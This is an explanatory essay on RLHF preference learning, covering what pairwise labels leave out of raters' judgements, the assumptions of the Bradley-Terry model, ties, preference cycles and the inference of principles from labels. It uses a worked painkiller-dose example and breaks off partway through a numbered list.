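# Information lost when human values are reduced to pairwise preference labels

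## How a person's judgement becomes a pairwise label

A pairwise label records which of two model answers to the same prompt a person, called the rater, preferred. Developers of language models collect these labels to teach qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as how blunt an answer should be or when a refusal is overcautious. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels to train a model to give answers that people would probably prefer.

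Much of the appeal of pairwise comparison is that it is easy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score. But the label records only which answer the rater chose. It omits the rater's reason, how weighty that reason was, how sure the rater felt, and whether the rater would choose differently in other circumstances. Training on these labels therefore requires an assumption in place of the missing information.

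### From a prompt to a trained model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a single numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

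Later developers built on the recipe OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors compared answers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. The developers then split each ranking into all the pairs it contained, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Each pair became a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

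The reward model was itself a language model, altered to output a numerical score instead of the next word. Training adjusted it until the preferred answer in a pair tended to score above the rejected one. This training used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The contractors labelled nothing at this stage, so their thoughts while comparing answers could affect the finished model only through the score.

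Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. As Lambert explains, it tackles the same optimisation problem by training the language model directly on the pairs. This makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it learns from the same three-field records, so it also misses whatever they leave out.

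Some information is lost after the rater has supplied it. OpenAI's contractors also rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and marked whether an answer made things up, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. The loss function that trained the reward model doesn't use any of these ratings or marks. In its early work on RLHF, Anthropic asked raters to place their preference on an eight-point scale and then, Lambert notes, reduced the result to a binary signal for training. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps any ratings separate.

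### A question about a painkiller

An invented case makes the omissions easier to see. A user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, a common painkiller. Answer A gives the dose for a healthy adult and warns about liver disease, alcohol and cold remedies that contain the same drug. Answer B declines to give a figure and refers the user to a pharmacist. A thoughtful rater might reason as follows:

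> A is better, because the figure is on the packet anyway and the pharmacy may be shut. It's much better, since B leaves the user with nothing. If the user had sounded suicidal, I would have chosen B. I'm not certain A's figure is right for a frail 80-year-old.

This short passage contains a reason, a strength, an exception and a doubt. The record that survives looks like this:

| Field | Content |
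|---|---|
| Prompt | The question about the maximum daily dose |
| Preferred answer | The text of answer A |
| Rejected answer | The text of answer B |

Another rater might have slightly preferred A because it was longer, without thinking of an exception or doubting the dose. That rater would leave the same record.

The label also omits the rater's instructions, which can determine which answer the rater chooses. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but asked raters to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater could choose A under the training priorities and B under the evaluation priorities without changing their mind about anything. The rater is also not the person who asked the question. OpenAI at one point had its contractors mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too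 much speculation about how people would use the answers. The painkiller rater likewise has to guess who wants to know the dose and why.

A binary label carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when the outcome is more predictable. If four in five raters would choose A, for example, a label carries about 0.72 bits on average. A label on a five-point scale, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and one on an eight-point scale carries at most log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

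Splitting a ranking into pairs does not add information. Nine answers yield 36 binary labels, but there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine answers without ties, so the ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. Many of the labels are implied by the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were separate data, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, and they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. A count of bits also doesn't show what kind of information is recorded. The extra bits on a five-point scale can record how strongly the rater prefers an answer, but not the reason for the preference.

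### What more records can and cannot restore

Combining many records can recover some of the information that a single record lacks. If a hundred raters compare the two painkiller answers and 80 choose A, we can estimate from their records that 80% of raters would choose A, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Pukdee and colleagues call what a collection of such records encodes the conditional preference distribution. It consists of the probability, for each prompt and each pair of answers, that one answer beats the other. One can estimate this probability for the painkiller pair by dividing the number of records in which A beat B by the number that compared A with B. The definition is the same whether the records come from people, an AI system or some other source.

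Developers can recover exceptions this way if someone thinks to look for them. A developer could collect labels for a second prompt in which the user mentions a liver disease. If most raters now choose B, the difference between the two sets of labels shows that the condition matters. Labels can also reveal some of the raters' reasons. For example, pairs of answers that differ only in length will show whether raters favour length. These comparisons require more labels. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number needed depends on how lopsided the preferences are (near-even ones are harder to learn) and on how well the comparisons connect the answers to one another.

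Other information cannot be recovered, however many records there are. If the records encode only these probabilities, two situations with the same probabilities everywhere will produce the same data. The 80% for answer A could come from raters who would each choose A four times out of five, or from a population in which four-fifths are firmly for A and one-fifth firmly against. One anonymous label from each rater is not enough to distinguish these cases. Similarly, if every rater picks A, the records show 100% whether A is much better or barely better. And if every rater assumed something that the prompt doesn't state, such as that the user was an adult, the records cannot show how their choices depended on it.

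Developers can repair the first of these two kinds of loss by spending more on well-chosen prompts and pairs. The second requires different data, such as a rating of strength, a written reason, or a code that links each rater's labels. Developers can also fill the gap with an assumption, as they do when they use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate strength of preference, but the resulting number is only as accurate as that assumption.

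### Three roles for the same label

Not every omission is a defect. A referendum does not record the voters' reasons, and few people think it should. Which losses matter depends on what the label is for, and here developers have often been vague. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that a rater's judgement may play:

- **Extension.** The rater applies the designers' own judgement to cases that they have no time to decide themselves. If the designers disagree with a label, they may simply overrule it.
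- **Evidence.** The rater supplies independent information, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Designers who ignore it are ignoring evidence.
- **Authority.** The rater helps to decide how the system should behave, as a member of a group that represents the public. The decision gives designers a reason to act even if they think it mistaken.

The role raters play determines how designers should choose them and combine their judgements. When raters extend the designers' own judgement, designers want raters who agree with them and can treat disagreement as noise. When raters provide evidence about facts, designers want experts. When raters provide evidence about community standards, designers want a representative sample, and Coyne argues that a yes-or-no majority is then the wrong summary because the aim is to measure the spread of opinion. When raters have authority, the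 group must also be random or representative, and the designers must agree to be bound by its decisions.

The painkiller question involves more than one role. Coyne uses the correctness of a model's statement about medication dosage as an example of factual evidence. The most damaging omission there is the rater's doubt, since a guess and a pharmacist's knowledge produce the same label. Whether an assistant should state a dose at all is a separate question. If a company regards it as its own policy, the label is an extension of the company's judgement. The most damaging omission is then the rater's reason, because designers who knew it could correct a rater who had misread the policy. If the public has a claim to settle the question, the reason matters less than who the raters were, how many dissented, how much was at stake for them, and which exceptions they meant to allow. The rater answers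 both questions with a single choice between A and B, and the record does not show which one determined the choice.

InstructGPT shows how easily the roles are confused. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is plainly extension. Yet they instructed raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne objects that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal conviction. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping, and Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for so complex a task. Some of the disagreement may be carelessness, and some may come from raters answering different questions,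 but nobody can tell the two apart from the labels alone.

Coyne proposes splitting the rater's task into separate qualities, each with its own pipeline and with raters and instructions suited to it. This would take more computing power, and Coyne concedes that it doesn't settle how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. The authority role, despite its democratic appeal, fits few existing datasets, because few come from representative groups and developers seldom agree to be bound by what raters decide. It is more realistic to describe most labels in use today as extension or evidence.

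### How far developers still rely on pairwise labels

Human comparisons are less central to training than they were in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now rely heavily on programs that check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. They also use language models to apply a constitution, which is a written list of principles for training or judging a model, or a rubric, which is a checklist for a particular prompt. Developers still use pairwise labels, partly because no program can check whether it was right to answer the painkiller question.

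Published recipes from 2026 differ in how much human labelling they still need. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, keeps an RLHF stage that uses human preferences from HelpSteer3 and from Arena, a public site where users compare anonymous models. For each prompt, its reward model compares every pair of answers from the model being trained, writing out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before scoring and ranking them. The previous version, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 40,000 came from HelpSteer3, with human labels on a scale from −3 to 3. The developers created others by getting a stronger model to write a bad answer and pairing it with a good answer from a weaker model.

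*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, collects no new human labels. It uses an existing open reward model and prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset whose human labels it uses only for analysis. It leaves instruction-following prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints. According to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, DeepSeek V4 replaced single-score reward models on hard-to-check tasks with one that writes out its judgement, which reduced the need for human labels but still required data built around rubrics.

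Pairwise comparison often remains even when a language model replaces the human rater. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a stated principle. *Kimi K2*, a Chinese model from 2025, ranked its own answers in pairs against rubrics, some of them written by people. A principle or rubric restores part of the reason for a choice, because it states in advance what should count. But if the output is still only a choice between two answers, the strength of the preference and the judge's doubts are still lost.

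Much of the shift from human to AI labels is due to price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but tend to repeat the same bias throughout the data. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though their mix of human and AI labels is not public. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check whether the finished models behave as the instructions to raters intended.

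## What the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Pairwise labels record only which answer a rater preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to convert the labels into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank competitors, such as sports teams, from the results of their matches. In RLHF, answers take the place of the teams and raters' choices take the place of the results. Using the model this way requires several assumptions about how people choose, each of which supplies information missing from the labels.

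### The formula and the noise behind it

Suppose answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B. Under the model, the chance that a rater prefers A is

> P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of beating B, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The odds that A beats B are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. They equal exp(r_A − r_B), so the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

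The formula follows from a simple model of how a rater chooses between two answers. Each answer has a fixed hidden score. The rater perceives each score plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher perceived score. The errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

Write d for r_A − r_B. If A's error is x, then A wins whenever B's error is below x + d. Averaging over every possible value of x gives

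> P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)) · exp(−exp(−x − d)) dx

The first two factors are the density of A's error, and the third is the chance that B's error is small enough for A to be preferred. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the expression into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity. The integral equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is the formula above.

The Bradley-Terry model does not specify what the error represents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat each rater as perfectly consistent but biased, so the randomness comes from which rater gets the question. They add that placing the randomness in the comparison itself can give the same formula. A good fit to the labels therefore does not show where the randomness comes from.

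Nothing about human judgement requires the errors to follow a Gumbel distribution either. If they are normally distributed, the same account leads to a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the Bradley-Terry version to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

### How training sets the scores

Developers train the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater chose. For one record the loss is

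> loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

and training lowers its average over all records. Each record pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome.

In the painkiller question, answer A gives the dose with warnings and answer B refers the user to a pharmacist. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters choose A, and let p be the model's current probability for A. In training, each of the 80 records raises the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − p, and each of the other 20 lowers it in proportion to p. These changes balance when 80(1 − p) = 20p, which gives p = 0.8 and a fitted gap of 1.39. DPO uses the same loss, but it replaces the separate score with a measure of how far the language model has raised or lowered an answer's probability.

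The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose response A scores 2.39 and response B scores 1. Adding 100 to both leaves the gap at 1.39, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes how this causes trouble when developers combine several reward models, because taking the lowest of several scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero. The paper's remedy is a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which keeps their midpoint near zero.

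The missing zero point matters for a single reward model too. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that pairwise training leaves differences between prompts undetermined, while training on numerical ratings pulls each prompt's scores towards the raters' averages. After pairwise training, a score of 3 for A on the painkiller question and 1 for a poem on a request for verse would not show that A is the better piece of work. The labels would also look the same whether both answers to a prompt were excellent or both were dreadful. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises the practical problem that developers struggle to set a trustworthy threshold for an acceptable answer.

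### One scale and one order

The model's most basic assumption is that a single number can sum up an answer. The painkiller rater weighed usefulness against risk and accuracy, but the model replaces that reasoning with a total, as though the rater had scored every quality on one scale with fixed weights.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, suspected that reward models trained only on chosen and rejected answers miss finer differences in quality. They trained a reward model jointly on pairwise labels and on ratings of separate attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They used only rated examples that also appeared in the pairwise data, so any gain could not come from new examples. On prompts unlike those in training, the answers this model favoured scored higher than those favoured by a model trained on pairwise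 labels alone, though the scores came from a larger reward model rather than from people.

Giving every answer a numerical score also puts the answers in a consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, a property called transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model makes a stronger assumption. Because the differences between scores add up, the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C.

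Suppose that answer C gives the maximum dose of paracetamol with no warnings, and that 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Each gap in score is 1.39, so the gap between A and C must be 2.77. The odds that a rater prefers A to C are then 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so the model predicts that 94.1% of raters will prefer A. (Thurstone's model predicts 95.4%.) The model can make this prediction without anyone comparing A with C, which is useful if the prediction is right.

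Now suppose that 100 raters do compare them, and only 60 choose A. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. Odds of 60 to 40 mean a gap of 0.41, and no three scores can have gaps of 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41. Yet every rater may be perfectly consistent. Imagine three groups:

- 60% want the dose with its warnings, and would sooner see a referral than a bare figure. They rank the answers A, B, C.
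- 20% think the assistant should not give doses, but if it does, they like a short answer better than a long one. They rank them B, C, A.
- 20% want the figure as briefly as possible. They rank them C, A, B.

Counting the groups gives exactly 80%, 80% and 60%. Training on these labels produces the scores that come closest to fitting them, without failing or raising a warning. Those scores depend on how often raters compared each pair.

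| Pair | Observed | Fitted, equal labels per pair | Fitted, a tenth as many A–C labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| B over C | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| A over C | 60% | 76% | 92% |

The raters' opinions are identical in both fits. Only the developer's plan for collecting labels changed, and this increased the score gap between A and C from about 1.15 to 2.40. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of answers from which the comparisons came.

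If the three groups were of equal size, two-thirds of raters would prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Munos and colleagues note that a population's preferences can form a cycle like this even when each member has a consistent ranking, and that researchers have long disputed whether an individual's preferences can too. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, attribute cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. Fitted to this balanced cycle, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if raters were indifferent, although each pair has a clear majority.

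### Other answers on offer, and ties

The model also assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else the rater could have chosen, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is doubtful for text. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, and an assistant guesses someone's favourite pet. Between "dog" and "cat", each guess wins half the time. If we add "feline" and extend the model to three options, it gives each word a third. The share for dogs falls from a half to a third only because "cat" now has a synonym. The model uses the assumption in place of information about which answers are near-duplicates.

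Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is not pronounced in ordinary RLHF, where raters see two answers at a time. It becomes serious if developers change the set of answers raters choose from. In their experiment, the prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When each query offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model learned to score the concise answers higher, even when a large majority of raters preferred the informative ones.

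Suppose raters each pick one favorite from three informative answers and one concise answer. If the 70% who want an informative answer split evenly among the three, each gets about 23%, and the concise answer comes first with 30%. OpenAI's method of splitting full rankings into pairs avoids this problem, because a rater who likes informative answers ranks all three above the concise one.

Adding a third answer to the data can reverse how a Bradley-Terry model ranks two others, even if no rater changes their mind about those two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained by RLHF on two answers chose the majority's favourite almost every time. With a third answer in the data, it switched almost entirely to the other of the original two. For example, suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. With labels for A and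 B alone, A scores higher. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks answers by total wins, which is known in voting theory as the Borda count. If each of the three pairs gets 100 labels, B wins 148 comparisons and A only 102, so the fitted model ranks B first.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties and divides all the probability between a win for A and a win for B. A rater who finds the answers equally good must still pick one, and the model treats that pick as a coin toss. With enough such raters, the split approaches 50–50 and the estimated gap between the answers' scores approaches zero. A 50–50 split also results when half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

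If the interface does offer a tie button, developers have to decide how to handle ties. Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Others discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) that the developers of Llama 3 kept only pairs in which one answer was better or significantly better.

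### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

The remaining assumption is that raters agree more often when one answer is better by a larger margin. Binary labels don't record that margin, so the model estimates it from the rate of agreement. A 60% majority becomes a score gap of 0.41, an 80% majority 1.39, and a 99% majority 4.60.

Inferring the size of a quality gap from how often raters agree is reasonable if raters waver more when two answers are closer in quality, as people do when they compare two similar weights by hand. The inference fails when agreement has another cause. If A and B are identical except that B has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose A, and the estimated gap will be huge. If raters divide evenly over whether the assistant should state a dose at all, the estimated gap will be zero, however much each side thinks is at stake. Researchers could test the assumption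 against a separate measure, such as how much people would pay to get the better answer.

The gap a reward model learns between two answers also depends on the raters, and it is larger when they are more careful. Sun and colleagues represent a rater's ability by a number β that multiplies the true gap, so that β = 0 means random labels and a very large β means perfect ones. With a true gap of 1, raters choose the better answer 73% of the time if β is 1 and 88% if β is 2. Because the labels depend only on the product of β and the true gap, a developer who sees 88% can't tell whether the raters were careful or the answers were very different in quality. The basic formula also assumes the same amount of noise in every comparison, although some questions are harder to judge than others.

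### Why one comparison fixes no finite gap

Most of these examples involve many raters judging the same pair, but in a typical preference dataset, one person compares two answers once and neither answer is judged again. For that single record, the loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, so the best estimate of the gap from this record alone is infinite.

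Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however we divide the answers into two groups, at least one answer in each group has beaten an answer in the other. A hundred raters who all prefer the same answer in a pair don't meet this condition, because raising the winner's score always improves the fit. A ranking of nine answers fails for the same reason, since the top answer wins all eight of its comparisons. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) handles such cases by adding a penalty to the fit.

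Reward modelling typically has far fewer comparisons per item than the setting in which the Bradley-Terry model works best. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A preference dataset with N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. For 10,000 answers, that is 5,000 comparisons against about 92,000, ignoring a constant factor.

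Reward models nevertheless produce finite gaps, partly because they compute scores from a numerical representation of the text rather than storing a separate score for each answer, so similar answers get similar scores. If raters across thousands of prompts usually but not always prefer a direct figure to a refusal, the conflicting labels limit the gap for all such pairs. The painkiller gap is then largely an estimate based on other people's choices about other questions. Its accuracy depends on whether the network has grouped the right questions together.

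The other source of finite gaps is regularisation, which is anything in training that limits the scores, such as a penalty on extreme values. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes how ordinary Bradley-Terry training can drive predicted probabilities towards 100%, and adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. The penalty in *Helping or Herding?* would not guarantee this by itself, because it applies to the sum of the two scores, and scores of 50 and −50 sum to zero.

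DPO has the same weakness. Raheja and Pochhi explain that it tends to overfit when raters always prefer one answer, and that a later method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), tries to address this. IPO trains the gap towards a fixed target of 1 instead of letting it grow, so the developers choose the size of the gap themselves.

### The case for using it anyway

The Bradley-Terry model can be a useful approximation even if it isn't a true account of how people choose, as long as it is accurate enough over the range of answers that developers compare. Sun and colleagues give it some theoretical support. Assuming that a true score exists, they prove that a neural network trained with the model converges on the true differences in score between answers, given enough labelled comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward.

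They also argue that a reward model may not need to measure how much better one answer is than another. If its job is to pick the best answer, it only has to rank the answers correctly, and any change of scale that preserves the order is harmless. Ranking requires a much weaker assumption, that raters are more likely to choose the better answer when the true gap is larger, whatever the exact relationship. Both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this assumption.

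Sun and colleagues use the argument to justify a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer, taken separately, won or lost. They compared it with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs and found it a workable alternative. The 80/80/60 example partly supports them, because the fitted order, A then B then C, agrees with every majority even though the fitted percentages are all wrong.

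The defence is strongest when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for RLHF, where the size of the score gap affects the result. Raheja and Pochhi show that the ideal outcome of RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose that model was equally likely to give A or B. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1.39 makes the trained model prefer A by about a million to one, while the gap of 0.58 from the equal-labels fit gives only about 300 to one. With β at 0.7, a gap of 1.39 gives about seven to one. Chen and colleagues used both values of β in their experiments. Gap sizes also matter when a change to the language model improves answers to some prompts and worsens answers to others, because training weighs the gains against the losses.

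Even the order of the options can be disputed. In the 51/51/99 example, the fitted model ranks B above A, although 51% of people prefer A. That looks like an error if the majority should decide, but B may well be the better choice if the 51% barely care and the 49% care a great deal. To settle this, we would need to know how strongly people prefer one option to the other, and nobody collected that information.

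### Models that allow ties

Two extensions of the model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold and declares a tie. Davidson proposed in 1970 that the chance of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. If λ stands for exp(r) and ν sets how common ties are, the chance that A wins is

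> Rao-Kupper: λ_A / (λ_A + ν·λ_B)
>
> Davidson: λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν·√(λ_A·λ_B))

Chen and colleagues set ν so that two equally good answers tie half the time, which means 3 in the first formula and 1 in the second. With those settings, a score gap of 1.39 leads to these predictions:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | none | 20% |
| Rao-Kupper | 57% | 35% | 8% |
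| Davidson | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Davidson's model keeps the odds among decided raters at 4 to 1, while Rao and Kupper's raises them to more than 7 to 1. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the results differ because Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from which option wins, while Rao and Kupper's mixes the two. The same votes will therefore yield different scores depending on which model a developer picks.

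Chen and colleagues built both into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. Adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. The modified versions could use the same pairs without getting worse results, and they kept the trained model closer to its starting point. No person had labelled these pairs as ties. For translation, the researchers chose the two outputs with the most similar automatic quality scores, and for summarisation they chose the pairs that an earlier DPO model separated least. The experiments therefore show that training can use near-tied pairs, but they don't show what a human rater means by a tie.

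*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two language models are equally able, and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws instead improved each of four rating systems' predictions of later votes, by a relative 0.5–3% on average across the datasets. Draws were 37% more likely on the questions GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how likely a draw was.

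A tie often means that the question was too easy to separate the models. The label may still be accurate for the two answers the rater saw, but by itself it doesn't distinguish between two good answers, two bad answers, and two answers the rater couldn't tell apart. A tie model only converts the frequency of ties into a threshold or a rate.

### Models that allow cycles

To represent a cycle, a model has to take both answers as input together. One approach is to give a language model the pair and train it to predict the winner. Such a model can express any pattern of preferences, but its prediction may change with the order of the answers, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

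*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the General Preference Model, which can represent cyclic preferences with less computation. It gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, the list has two numbers, which can be pictured as a hand on a clock face. The preference between two answers depends on the lengths of their hands and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three hands of length 1, spaced evenly around the dial, produce a cycle in which each answer beats the next about 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which one of the two numbers is the same for every answer. On data built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model was almost always right, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

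On the clock, no answer can beat every member of a cycle, because an answer beats only those within half a turn of it in one direction, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. This is a problem when one answer is plainly best and the others form a cycle but differ only in style. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists of numbers help, but that for any fixed length there is still some cycle whose members no single answer can all beat. Their model adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the cyclic part.

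In the 80/80/60 example, this split gives score gaps of 0.60 between A and B and between B and C, plus a push of 0.79 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The push adds to the first two gaps and subtracts from the gap between A and C, so together they reproduce all three percentages exactly. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model improved accuracy by a modest 1.23% with a small base model, but the test was not designed to measure how common cycles are.

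A cycle has no best answer, so developers must decide what to train towards instead. Munos and colleagues train the language model to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In a balanced cycle of three answers, the model gives each one a third of the time. In their example of a nearly balanced cycle, a model trained with ordinary RLHF always gives one answer, and switches entirely to another when the proportions of raters change slightly. The same change barely affects the mixture.

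The General Preference Model and its successor still learn from chosen and rejected answers, so they improve only the description of how often each answer wins. The 0.79 push in the painkiller example could still come from three groups with firm rankings or from identical raters who waver, and it would be the same no matter how much any of them cared.

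## The reasons behind a choice

The painkiller rater chose answer A partly because the figure is on the packet anyway. But answer A is also longer than answer B, contains a number, mentions alcohol and doesn't send the user elsewhere, and any of these differences could explain the label. The reason matters because it affects which answer the rater would choose for the next question. A model trained to favour length, rather than to supply the requested fact, would pad a reply about bus times.

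### One label, many explanations

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, not a university that comes early in the alphabet, but a statistical model starts without the common sense to assume this.

Suppose a reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers and computes the score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Write δ for the list of differences between the chosen and rejected answers, and p for the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. One training step on the Bradley-Terry loss then changes the weights by

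> change in weights = step size × (1 − p) × δ

Every difference between the options gets credit for the choice in proportion to its size, whether or not the rater noticed it. Wojtowicz and colleagues represented each option with 4,096 numbers and asked each person to make 20 choices. That leaves at least 4,076 independent directions in which the weights on those numbers could change without affecting the predicted probability of any of the 20 choices.

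Collecting more labels helps only if some pairs separate the possible reasons, as pairs that differ only in length do.

### A flurk in the glooben

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose raters rated how much better one answer was and wrote down their reasons. A user complained of having "a flurk in my glooben", which is nonsense. Response 1 apologised, said "I don't speak whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The rater preferred Response 2, which was longer, picked out the two unfamiliar words and asked for more context.

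In the written explanation, the rater found Response 2 more open and accommodating, called Response 1 "a little snarky", and thought the request for English seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the label could reasonably guess that the rater wanted a fuller and more precise reply. A principle in favour of detail, based on that guess, would not reflect the rater's reason and could reward a long, dismissive reply over a short, friendly one.

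In another pair from the same dataset, the user asked the assistant to act as an explainer and go into depth. Response 1 only asked for the topic, while Response 2 also listed how it would explain it. The longer response won again, but this time the rater gave its more detailed plan as a reason. This difference between the two pairs appears only in the written reasons, because the labels look alike.

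The glooben pair shows that a plausible guess can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Bell and colleagues ran a keyword search on HelpSteer2's written reasons and found words about tone in only 3.6% of them, against 25.1% for factual accuracy. Guessing from the substance of an answer may work better across the dataset than it does for this pair.

### Guessing principles from labels

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse Anthropic's constitutional method, which uses written principles to produce labels. They start from existing labels and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible. Their method has five steps:

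1. Show a language model one pair of answers with its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Convert the principles into numerical representations and group the similar ones.
3. Keep one principle from each group, picked at random.
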